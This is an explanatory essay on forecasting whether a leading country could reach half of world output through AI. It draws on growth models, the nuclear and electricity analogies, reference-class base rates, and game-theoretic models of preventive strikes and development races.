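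Forethought finds the objection about copying much stronger. AI would make mental work abundant, so factories, raw materials and manual workers would become more valuable. Most of these are outside any one country. Competing American AI companies would want to sell their services to the owners of foreign factories, so many of the first advanced robots might appear abroad and build more robots there. A government could ban such sales, but it would be giving up income now for a larger share later. Forethought suspects such a ban would take a coup, or an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian countries.

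One reader's comment on Forethought's essay makes the strongest case for the opposing view. The commenter argues that once AI does all the research, no human needs to know the secrets, so rivals have no employees to bribe and nowhere to place a human spy. A leader deep into an intelligence explosion should also be better at stopping cyberattacks. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a head start of years could outgrow the rest of the world, unless other nations attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument is good for software but weaker for robots and chips, because a buyer can take them apart.

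Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, built a model for RAND in which a lead can either fade or grow. One economy gets a head start of 3 to 24 months over another. The model then follows the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Copying narrows the gap in quality, and the gap in use narrows as the leader runs out of new places to use AI. Working against this, better AI attracts more users, and more use produces data that improves the AI. If there is plenty of hardware, this loop makes the lead grow when:

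βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases use, and λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the two gaps would otherwise close. If both rates are 20 per cent a year, λₓλ_z is 0.04. The lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.3, since their product of 0.09 is larger than 0.04, and fades if both are 0.1.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different values, and only about a fifth of the runs converged. In 39 to 62 per cent of the converged runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose. He let the rate at which the technology gap changes vary evenly from −0.3 to 0.5 a year, so five-eighths of the runs began with a self-reinforcing lead in technology,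 and those runs produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold leads. The upper limit of 0.5 comes partly from assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra speed would remain despite copying, which nobody has measured.

In the other runs that diverged, the gap grew slowly, and the leader ended up only about 30 per cent richer on average. If the United States gained 30 per cent on the rest of the world, its share would rise from 26 to 31 per cent, while a hundredfold gain would raise it to 97 per cent. The running question requires a 2.85-fold gain, which falls between the two.

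The model also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that firms can deploy it reliably. It is more useful for identifying which feedbacks matter. Apart from self-improving AI, the leader mainly gained a hundredfold lead by spending its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more. A shortage of chips could therefore protect a rich leader as well as hold it back.

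### The case for small effects

Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect, 4.6 per cent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4 per cent. He reached the first figure by estimating that about 20 per cent of tasks were exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within the decade. He reached the second by estimating that AI would cut labour costs on the automated tasks by 27 per cent, which would reduce their total costs by about 14.4 per cent.

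The estimate describes AI as it was in the early 2020s, so it doesn't apply to a world in which AI can do most remote work. But the same method can be used with other numbers. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, productivity would rise by 25 per cent, or about 2.2 log points a year for ten years. That would be a very large boom, but the American share would reach only about 30 per cent even if no other country gained anything. The method is crude for changes this large, and it leaves out the accelerating growth that Forethought expects.

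Official analysis often stops short of considering explosive growth. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to perform all human tasks would bring explosive growth, but it limits its analysis to "narrow" or "specialized" AI, so its conclusions aren't evidence against explosive growth. Another White House document, *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), compares AI with the industrial revolution, which sent industrialising countries far ahead of the others, but it also promotes the administration's plans for "American AI dominance".

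A RAND growth model for 2025 to 2045 includes a "Tool World", where AI remains a set of specialised aids, and an "Agent World", where AI agents can act and replicate themselves. Embracing agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If the United States gained that much for 20 years and other countries gained nothing, it would produce about 43 per cent of world output in 2045. If other countries gained half as much extra growth, the US share would be about 34 per cent. Both shares are below half, even though the scenario is meant to represent AGI.

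Work on gaps between countries often compares rich countries with poor ones, but for the American share of world output to reach half, the United States has to pull away from China, Europe and Japan. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti and colleagues (2025), estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, in the magazine Asterisk, goes further and argues that countries without frontier AI may permanently lose their economic and political leverage. Both could be right and hardly affect whether the American share reaches half, because low-income countries produce less than 1 per cent of world output.

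*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the most general reason to expect slow change. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and their adoption. Methods may advance in months, but people and institutions change their habits over years or decades, particularly where mistakes can be fatal. A hospital can't use AI to treat patients merely because the AI has passed an exam. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that people will keep control of important decisions and that many jobs will shift to supervising AI.

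The best argument against expecting slow adoption is that AI able to do remote work would be easier to adopt than earlier technologies. Firms had to redesign their factories to make good use of electric motors, but firms today already know how to employ people who work from home and take instructions by email. The AI could also write the manuals and retrain the staff. This would remove some of the delay, but it wouldn't shorten clinical trials for drugs or make regulators more willing to license robot surgeons.

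Work that can be done remotely also earns only a limited share of the world's income. Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, found that jobs people could do entirely from home accounted for 46 per cent of American wages. If that share held worldwide and labour received 60 per cent of world output, remote work would earn about 28 per cent of world output. Suppose American AI took over all of this work worldwide for the same total price, and the United States kept 26 per cent of all other output. It would then have about 46 per cent of world output, or just under 50 per cent if labour received the 70 per cent that Sytsma assumes. The real figure would probably be lower, because poor countries have fewer office jobs and competition would cut the price. To pass half, the United States would also have to outgrow others in physical production, or sell a great deal of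 work that nobody pays for today.

### Growth and delay

The two sides disagree about whether AI can replace physical as well as mental labour, how quickly an economy can expand both, and how long other countries take to copy the leader. For the running question, much of this disagreement is about how fast AI makes an economy grow and how many years the rest of the world lags behind.

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, compares the leader in AI to a cyclist who reaches a downhill stretch first. The riders behind may be only seconds away, but the gap widens as the leader accelerates. In the foundation's central scenario, slower adoption leaves average incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

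The same reasoning works for the leader's share of world output. Suppose every economy grows by 3 log points a year until AI raises its growth rate to g, and that this happens L years later in the rest of the world than in the leading country. During the delay, the leader's output relative to everyone else's grows by a factor of:

e^((g − 3) × L / 100)

(g − 3) × L has to be about 105 for the United States to reach half, and about 159 for China.

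| Growth with AI, log points a year | Delay needed for the United States | Delay needed for China |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 years | 23 years |
| 30 | 3.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 69 (output doubles every year) | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |

At 10 log points a year, no plausible lead in AI would be enough by 2045. At 69 log points, which matches Forethought's guess that physical capital could double in about a year after AGI, a delay of 19 months would be enough. With a delay of seven months, American output would have to grow about sixfold in a year. If growth also rises with the size of the economy, as in Forethought's equation, the leader could keep gaining after the others adopted AI, and the table would overstate the delays needed.

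The important delay is in production, which can be much longer than the lag between models. Sytsma cites estimates that a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5. A country that started building only after seeing a rival's economy take off could easily be four years behind. But China and Europe are already building, and American companies would have a strong incentive to sell to them, so the average delay for the rest of the world might be much shorter.

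Growth of 30 log points a year is harder to believe. No large economy has sustained even half that rate for a decade, and the leader would have to reach it by about 2041 to gain a four-year lead over everyone else before 2045. The lack of precedent isn't decisive, since no economy has been able to manufacture workers either, but most economists still don't expect growth that fast.

If AI can do most remote work by 2035, a forecaster might put the chance of growth that fast in time at 15 per cent and the chance of a long enough delay at one in three, for a combined chance of 5 per cent. Slower growth combined with a large American share of the world's remote work might add 3 points, for a total of 8 per cent on the second condition. All of these numbers are guesses, and the 15 per cent matters most. A forecaster who found Forethought's feedback loop convincing enough to raise it to 50 per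 cent would get a total of about 20 per cent.

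## Choosing and testing historical analogies

People who call AI "the new electricity", or compare it with the atomic bomb, are making a forecast. They claim that two cases share a cause and will therefore share an effect. For example, they might argue that electricity changed factories slowly because owners had to rebuild them around it, and that AI should change firms slowly because it also forces them to reorganise. This argument fails if rebuilding didn't cause the delay, if firms can use AI without reorganising, or if some other property of AI speeds up the change.

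Historical comparisons often leave out what caused the past effects. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for the size of the change, and to computing for its continuity with the past. Each comparison may be fair, but someone who picks a different past case for each effect must already have some idea of which effects to expect, so the cases add little.

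### Reasoning from Korea

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether to send American troops to fight a ground war in Vietnam. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, used declassified documents and interviews with senior officials to work out how Johnson and his advisers reasoned. Khong argues that leaders use historical parallels to judge what kind of problem they face, what is at stake and whether an option will work, and not only, as many suspect, to justify decisions they have already made.

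Three cases mattered most in American thinking about Vietnam. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, but a world war followed anyway, so giving way in Vietnam looked dangerous. In Korea, American troops had saved a non-communist south from a communist north, so intervention looked feasible. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists had beaten the French army, which suggested that the Americans could lose too.

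The details of what officials chose are the best evidence that they meant these comparisons seriously. The comparison with Munich would have justified almost any amount of force. In Korea, however, China had entered the war after American troops advanced towards its border. Someone reasoning from Korea would fight but escalate gradually, and Johnson did so, although his military chiefs wanted much heavier bombing.

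George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Vietnam was not South Korea. In 1950 the United States had a United Nations mandate, many allies, a fairly stable government in Seoul and an open invasion to repel. It had none of these in Vietnam. His colleagues could see the differences but gave them little weight. Drawing on social psychology, Khong explains that policymakers often use analogies badly because people match cases on surface features, such as a divided Asian country with a communist north, and then discount evidence against the match.

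In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present case before relying on a past one, and then to list the likenesses and differences between the two. One of their examples is the American swine flu scare of 1976, which began when a new strain killed a soldier in New Jersey. Scientists thought the strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and it did, but nobody knew whether it would spread. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the pandemic never came.

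A list of similarities between AI and an earlier technology doesn't show which ones matter for a forecast. AI and the atomic bomb both frightened some of the scientists who built them, but that doesn't help predict how many countries will have either. Forecasters have to say which similarity would cause the outcome they predict.

### A test in four steps

1. Name the outcome that the analogy is supposed to predict.
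2. Name the feature that produced this outcome in the old case.
3. Ask whether AI has that feature, and whether it is likely to keep it.
4. Look for another case that had the feature but turned out differently.

People tend to skip the last step, which is to look for a case with the same feature but a different outcome. Johnson's advisers had such a case. A Western army fighting Asian communists alongside a local anti-communist government had held its ground in Korea, but a similar combination had failed at Dien Bien Phu. One counterexample doesn't refute an analogy, but it does show that the feature isn't enough to produce the outcome, so the forecaster has to find out what else was different.

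### Nuclear weapons

Few states got the bomb, and that is the outcome most worth borrowing from nuclear history. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts ten in nearly eighty years, one of which, South Africa, gave its weapons up. Dozens more could have built or acquired them, and American officials in the 1960s feared that many would.

The usual explanation is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, expensive plants that other countries can often detect. Vermeer's comparison of nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering supports this, since he finds that governments have far more trouble controlling nonphysical assets than physical ones. He thinks a nuclear-style international regime could suit AI that threatened broad harm, took substantial resources to acquire and use, and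 depended on equipment inspectors could monitor. For AI that was just as dangerous but easy to get, he considers the rules for genetic engineering a better model.

AI only partly shares nuclear weapons' dependence on scarce, detectable materials. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which few companies can make, in data centres that are visible in satellite images. But the finished model is a file, so a spy who steals it needs only enough chips to run it, whereas a spy who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium. The nuclear analogy therefore works better for predicting who can build the best AI than for predicting who can use capable AI.

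Battleships are a useful counterexample. The dreadnoughts of the early twentieth century were very expensive and impossible to hide, and only a few countries had shipyards that could build them. Brazil couldn't build one, but it had two by 1910 because a British yard and its partners were willing to sell them. Having few makers limits the spread of a weapon only if the makers refuse to sell, as the nuclear powers mostly did. AI companies compete for foreign customers, so they look more like the shipyards than the nuclear powers.

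Arms control also depends on being able to tell military technology from civilian technology, as Vaynman and Volpe explain in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Nuclear arms control was possible partly because nuclear weapons depend on observable infrastructure in a narrow niche of the economy. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors could check a treaty only by going through a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks.

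Within weeks of its first test, the atomic bomb also changed what one state could do to another, because using it required a few aircraft and crews rather than a reorganised economy. AI that broke through a rival's cyber defences might have an equally sudden effect, but AI that did accounts and designed machine parts would take longer to have one because firms would first have to adopt it.

### The plan that failed in 1946

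In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed putting all potentially dangerous atomic work, from uranium mining onwards, under an international authority with its own inspectors. No state could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. In December the commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

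In 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Bombs needed scarce, detectable materials then, just as they had when Baruch made his proposal in 1946, so this can't explain why one negotiation failed and the other succeeded. The two powers' positions had changed more. In 1946, only the United States had the bomb, and Stalin would have had to open his country to inspectors and stop his own programme while the Americans still had theirs. By 1968, both countries had thousands of warheads and an interest in keeping everyone else from getting any.

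If this history is a guide to AI, a treaty that freezes one country's lead looks unlikely, and a pact between two countries with similar AI to keep it from others looks more plausible. Even that pact might not be signed until 2057, if AI able to do most remote work arrived in 2035 and diplomats again needed 22 years. Helping other countries in exchange for restraint can also do harm. Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme to share civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced many of the most important parts of today's controls.

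Both outcomes come from one technology and one pair of rivals, so they can't establish a general rule. They do show that visible materials alone are not enough to produce a treaty.

### Electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, examine how electricity affected military power from the late nineteenth century to the Second World War. They extend Ding's theory of how technology spreads through economies to cover armed forces, and expect general-purpose technologies to have broad, delayed effects that favour countries with strong civilian industries in those technologies.

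The delay is clearest in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Electric motors provided just under 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The full effect on productivity came only in the 1920s, about four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb.

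Armed forces adopted some uses of electricity much faster than others. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other countries quickly copied them. The US Navy could have had radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because a captain with a radio had to take orders from people on land. The First World War, acts of Congress and presidential orders forced the change. The AI guidance modules in Ukraine resemble searchlights because they improve a job soldiers already do. AI that makes a commander's decisions would be more like radio, since it would reduce the commander's authority.

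Almost nobody foresaw which military uses of electricity would matter. Popular magazines predicted electric death rays. In 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who had championed electricity for two decades, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s, Britain's Air Ministry was still worried enough about a German death ray to consult the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He dismissed the idea and said he was working on detecting things by radio, work that led to radar. By analogy, a forecast that AI will affect most parts of an armed force is safer than one about a particular weapon.

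Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry made the difference. The Russian armed forces trained scientists, sponsored research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. They were the first to jam radio in combat, against the Japanese in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical company, and its industry imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt their marching orders, so the Germans could read them. The Germans captured 100,000 men.

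Russia was poorer than Britain, so its failure might have had nothing to do with electricity. Ding and Dafoe therefore also look at submarines, which had few civilian uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and the best of them matched foreign designs. General backwardness can't fully explain Russia's failure if it could keep up in submarines.

This comparison is clever, but the gap in electrification could still be due partly to poverty. A poor country can concentrate its few experts on a small fleet, whereas the cost of telephones and trained operators for a whole army rises with the army's size. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that a single case can't show how far their theory generalises.

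Adopting electricity was not enough to bring the gains in Germany. German factories electrified at a similar rate to American ones, going from 20 per cent of horsepower in 1907 to 76 per cent in 1933, but they remained less productive because they used the power inefficiently. This supports the emphasis on reorganisation and suggests that counts of firms using AI are even less informative. The American share of world output had already doubled by 1913, before electricity had its full effect on American factories, so electricity explains only part of the rise in American power.

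Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects could take until the 2050s to arrive. If 2012 is matched to the dynamo of 1871, 2045 corresponds to 1904, when electric motors were only beginning to spread through American factories. But the result depends on the starting date, which is a matter of choice. Counting forty years from the first AI research in the 1950s would put the effects in the 1990s, and counting from GPT-4 would put them in 2063. Ding and Dafoe also cite evidence that successive general-purpose technologies have taken less time to raise productivity. The electricity case is therefore a good reason to expect a delay, but it can't be used to calculate how long the delay will be.

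### What the two analogies predict

| | If AI is like nuclear weapons | If AI is like electricity | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sudden, with a shift in power soon after the first success | Slow, with the main gains decades after the invention | Models improve quickly on tests but much less on real work, which favours electricity so far |
| Number of powers | A handful of states have it | Nearly every state uses it, but those with strong industries gain most | The American lead in chips fits the nuclear case; open models and copying fit electricity |
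| Arms control | Possible, but late and partial | None, because civilian and military uses are the same | Chip controls fit the nuclear case; the difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI fits electricity |
| Risk of war | High in crises, though fear of retaliation restrains both sides | No clear effect on whether wars start, but they use far more machines | AI drones in Ukraine fit electricity; no nuclear-style AI crisis has tested the alternative |

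The last row is the weakest. Electrified industry helped Britain go from 154 aircraft in 1914 to building 30,000 a year by the end of the war, but this is evidence about how states fought rather than why they fought. The absence of an AI crisis between great powers up to 2026 is weak evidence about 2040, because current systems couldn't disarm a rival. Fearon, in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that even AGI would leave nuclear powers able to destroy each other.

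A forecaster can use both analogies. Making the best AI resembles making a nuclear bomb in that few can do it, while using AI resembles using electricity. If the makers sell access, as they did in 2026, electricity is the better guide to AI's effect on world output. It would be a worse guide if a government stopped sales abroad and kept the best AI for its own industries.

### From one case to a reference class

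To estimate a probability, forecasters need more than a single analogy. They collect a set of comparable past cases, called a *reference class*, and calculate how often the outcome occurred among them, called the *base rate*. For the running question, they might ask how often the leading country in a general-purpose technology went on to produce more than half of world output.

Almost every list of such technologies includes steam, electricity and computing. No leader reached half in any of the three, but three cases are compatible with nearly anything. Even if the true chance each time were 63 per cent, three failures in a row would happen about once in twenty tries. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of success next time as:

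(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of successes and n is the number of cases. With no successes in three cases, the estimate is 20 per cent. The economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list 24 technologies, starting with the domestication of plants. If no leader reached half in any of those, the estimate falls to about 4 per cent. This fivefold difference comes entirely from the choice of list. Nobody has output figures for the Neolithic, so the number of successes in the longer list is partly a guess.

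Even a longer list of general-purpose technologies is biased, because historians gave steam and electricity that label after seeing how they turned out. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast such technologies with inventions like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. In 1890 an observer could easily have put the light bulb and the dynamo in the same class. A fairer reference class for AI would include everything that well-informed people called revolutionary at a similar stage, such as nuclear power, which the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1954 expected to make electricity "too cheap to meter".

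The choice of reference class can settle the argument before anyone looks at the evidence. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology changes. Someone who looks at individual technologies sees growth that eventually levels off. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts this, but he looks at the whole succession of technologies and sees each one building on the last, so that progress keeps accelerating. The historian Henry Adams reasoned similarly in the 1900s. He started from how fast coal output was doubling and wrongly concluded that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

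A forecaster can reduce this problem by choosing the reference class before counting the outcomes, defining it only by features that people could observe at the time, and trying at least one other reasonable class. If the base rates differ by a factor of five, as they do here, they should have little weight in the forecast.

### A technology that does the thinking

No case on these lists involves a technology that could do most intellectual work itself. Computers come closest, but people still had to decide what to compute and write the programs. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that AI is qualitatively different from the steam engine because it automates thinking instead of physical labour. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) points out that general-purpose technologies often bring a new "method of invention", but in every earlier case people did the inventing.

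If this is right, it undermines the main lesson drawn from electricity. Factories took decades to electrify partly because engineers had to work out, plant by plant, how to use motors well. AI that could do the engineers' job might avoid a similar delay. Adding more cases wouldn't help, because every case in the reference class shares this limitation.

In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) expects AI to have gradual and uneven effects as long as it remains a general-purpose technology like earlier ones. If it ends up replacing human labour in most areas, he thinks the closest precedents are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Both changed nearly everything about how people lived, but they are better precedents for the size of the change than for its speed, since farming took thousands of years to spread and Britain's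 economic rise took well over a century.

A historical analogy that fails as a whole can still help constrain one part of a forecast. Electrification, for example, was delayed partly by intellectual work, such as designing new factory layouts, and partly by physical constraints, since owners had to build power stations and were reluctant to scrap working steam engines. Some of the delay was also political, like naval captains' dislike of radio. Suppose the intellectual work caused half of a forty-year delay. AI that did this work ten times faster would cut those 20 years to two, but the other 20 would remain, for a total of 22. For AI that arrived in 2035 to have its full effect by 2045, the physical and political delays would have to shrink by more than half as well.

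The figure of one half is a guess, and a critic could reply that better planning also speeds up construction and persuasion. Evidence can help resolve this disagreement, which is much narrower than whether AI is like electricity. If firms that use AI heavily in the late 2020s still take as long as before to open a chip factory or get a drug approved, the physical and political delays have persisted.

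History helps least with the part of the running question about whether AI able to do most remote work will exist by 2035. Trends in capability are better evidence for that. The history of electricity is mainly evidence about whether one state can then pull far enough ahead. The 8 per cent suggested earlier for that condition already allows for slow adoption, so lowering it again because of electricity would count the same evidence twice. The nuclear case is evidence about how rivals respond. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, even though the United States kept its designs secret and refused to sell. Soviet spies helped to end it, and a leader in AI would have to worry about spying too. But the Soviet Union needed only a few bombs to end the monopoly, while a country that fell behind in AI would have to catch up across its whole economy.

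## Modelling how rival states respond

A country on course to produce more than half of world output would give every other large country a reason to stop it. Forecasters who use trend lines or growth models usually leave this out, because they assume that other countries will carry on as before. The faster the leader pulls ahead, the more reason rivals have to sabotage its data centres or close their markets to it, so it could end up with a smaller share of world output than if it had grown more slowly. A forecaster can therefore be right about the technology but wrong about whether it raises or lowers the leader's share.

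A formal model of these reactions lists the players, what each can do, and how much each values every possible outcome. The modeller then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. The values are the modeller's guesses, and real governments may not act as the equilibrium predicts, which is one reason researchers also run games with human players. Models are most useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion depends on.

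### How the offence-defence balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that whether a new technology favours attack or defence can depend on how much of it both sides have. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but not its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have fortified the Belgian border too.

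One model of an invasion has a front with, say, ten places to attack, each with room for one unit of troops from each side. At each place, only the attacking troops in excess of twice the defender's strength get through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at each place, and a total of 1.2 attacking units get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a unit at each place, and no attackers get through.

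The same thing can happen with software. Suppose that a program has 10 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds it and the defender doesn't, which has a probability of x(1 − x). The chance that it ends up with at least one usable flaw is:

1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw | The same, if a fifth of the flaws the defender finds stay open |
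|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 95% | 39% | 92% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at finding software flaws, improvement on both sides helps the attacker, because the two tend to find different flaws. Once both are very good, the defender finds nearly all of them. AI that searches code would make both sides better at finding flaws, so the damage AI-assisted hackers do in the late 2020s could be a poor guide to the damage they do in 2045.

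The last column departs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a flaw is closed as soon as the defender finds it. Hospitals and power companies can take months to install a fix. If a fifth of the flaws the defender finds stay open, the advantage hardly moves to defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that programmers add no new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Changing the last assumption would help the defender, because two sides searching with similar AI would tend to find the same flaws.

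The assumption of equal skill matters even more. If a leader in AI finds 99 per cent of flaws and a laggard finds 50 per cent, the leader has a 99.9 per cent chance of finding a way into the laggard's software, while the laggard has a 5 per cent chance of finding a way into the leader's. A large lead could therefore protect the leader's secrets and slow copying, although an employee could still steal them.

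The shift to defence also requires that the defender can eventually cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible for missile defence, because interceptors packed closely enough to form a wall would get in one another's way. Without such a wall, adding equal numbers of missiles and interceptors helps the attacker. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, an average of one missile gets through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and 100 get through when 1,000 face 1,000. Defensive drones could hover, coordinate and each destroy several attackers, so a swarm might be able to close off the air around a ship, but Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "far from certain".

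A correct prediction that AI will favour attack doesn't show that states will be worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack and defence are closer to balanced, because deterrence is expensive and wars are large. A strong advantage for attack makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and shorter. If the advantage moves gradually from defence to attack, states could therefore suffer most midway through the shift.

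### When a laggard strikes first

Suppose a state is losing the AI race. It values keeping its independence at 1 and being dominated at 0. A strike on the leader's laboratories and data centres might preserve its independence but would bring losses, so it values striking at 0.4. If it thinks the leader will achieve dominance with probability p, waiting is worth 1 − p. It strikes when 1 − p is less than 0.4, that is, when p is more than 0.6.

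This calculation depends on what the rival believes, regardless of what AI can really do. A rival that wrongly put p at 70 per cent could attack a leader with no path to dominance, and one that put p at 30 per cent would not attack a leader about to achieve it. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how close anyone is to building it. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined which conditions would push states towards such an attack. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring decisive and lasting advantages to whoever gets it first.

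The value of 0.4 needs explaining too. Let s be the chance that a strike works and k its cost in retaliation, lost trade and lives. A strike helps only if it works and the leader would otherwise have become dominant, so it is worthwhile when:

p > k / s

If s is 0.5 and k is 0.3, the threshold is again 60 per cent. This version makes it easier to compare the methods Mueller describes for preventing an attack. Hardening data centres and keeping spare ones reduces s. If s falls to 0.25, the threshold rises above 100 per cent and the laggard never strikes. But the leader has to pay for these measures in advance, and the laggard may attack whatever is still exposed. Threatening retaliation raises k, but only if the laggard believes the threat and expects to be caught, and a laggard planning a quiet act of sabotage might do neither.

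Reassurance works by making second place less bad. If the laggard valued second place at 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 86 per cent. Mueller suggests sharing technology, or even leaving some AI facilities open to attack so that rivals don't fear being helpless. He also cites Japan in 1941, which began a disastrous war because its prospects in peace looked desperate. But the laggard may not want to strike. China might let American companies pay for the research and then copy it, and destroying their laboratories would then be self-defeating.

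The period before power shifts is the most dangerous in this kind of model. Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* models one state trying to keep another from getting nuclear weapons. War can happen only before the other state gets them. Afterward the two always reach a bargain, because both can see what they would lose in a war and prefer to compromise. AI would fit this pattern if the leader stopped short of dominance. If the leader would become fully dominant, it would then have little need to bargain, so its rival would have more reason to act before that happened.

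### Forecasts that change behaviour

If p depends on what governments believe, publishing a forecast can change p and so help make the forecast wrong. Suppose analysts raise their published estimate of the leader's chance of dominance from 50 to 70 per cent. The laggard's threshold for attacking is 60 per cent, so it now has a reason to attack. If it has an 80 per cent chance of attacking, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working, the leader's actual chance of dominance falls to 0.7 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 42 per cent.

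Both numbers are correct, but the leader's 70 per cent chance of dominance assumes that rivals do nothing, while the 42 per cent chance allows for how they will respond. A laggard deciding whether to strike needs the first number. If it used the second by mistake, it would decide to wait, which would raise the leader's chance back to 70 per cent. Forecasters should therefore say which responses they have allowed for. These forecasts are also hard to score, because after a successful attack nobody can check what would have happened without one.

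Import AI concludes from this that telling officials AI could transform the balance of power may make an attack more likely, but that saying nothing would leave them unprepared. Silence would do little to keep the idea from them, because AI companies have been telling governments for years that the technology will be decisive. A forecaster can still help by publishing the reasons for doubt along with the numerical forecast, particularly evidence that a state in second place could keep its independence.

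### What race models assume

Race models ask how much risk developers will take to finish first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave the standard account. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team chooses how careful to be. Care slows it down, but less care means a higher chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone. In the version in which all the teams know one another's abilities, the chance of disaster is:

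1 − lead / enmity

The lead is how far the best team is ahead of the next, on a scale where giving up all precautions is worth 1. Enmity runs from 0, for teams that don't mind losing to a careful rival, to 1, for teams that consider losing to one as bad as a disaster. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the risk is zero. With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent at full enmity and 50 per cent at an enmity of 0.4. Close races are the most dangerous because the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows.

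This result assumes that the winner takes all and that taking more care always slows a team down. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities, and even when they know more about their own. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that the model doesn't explain why teams invest in the first place.

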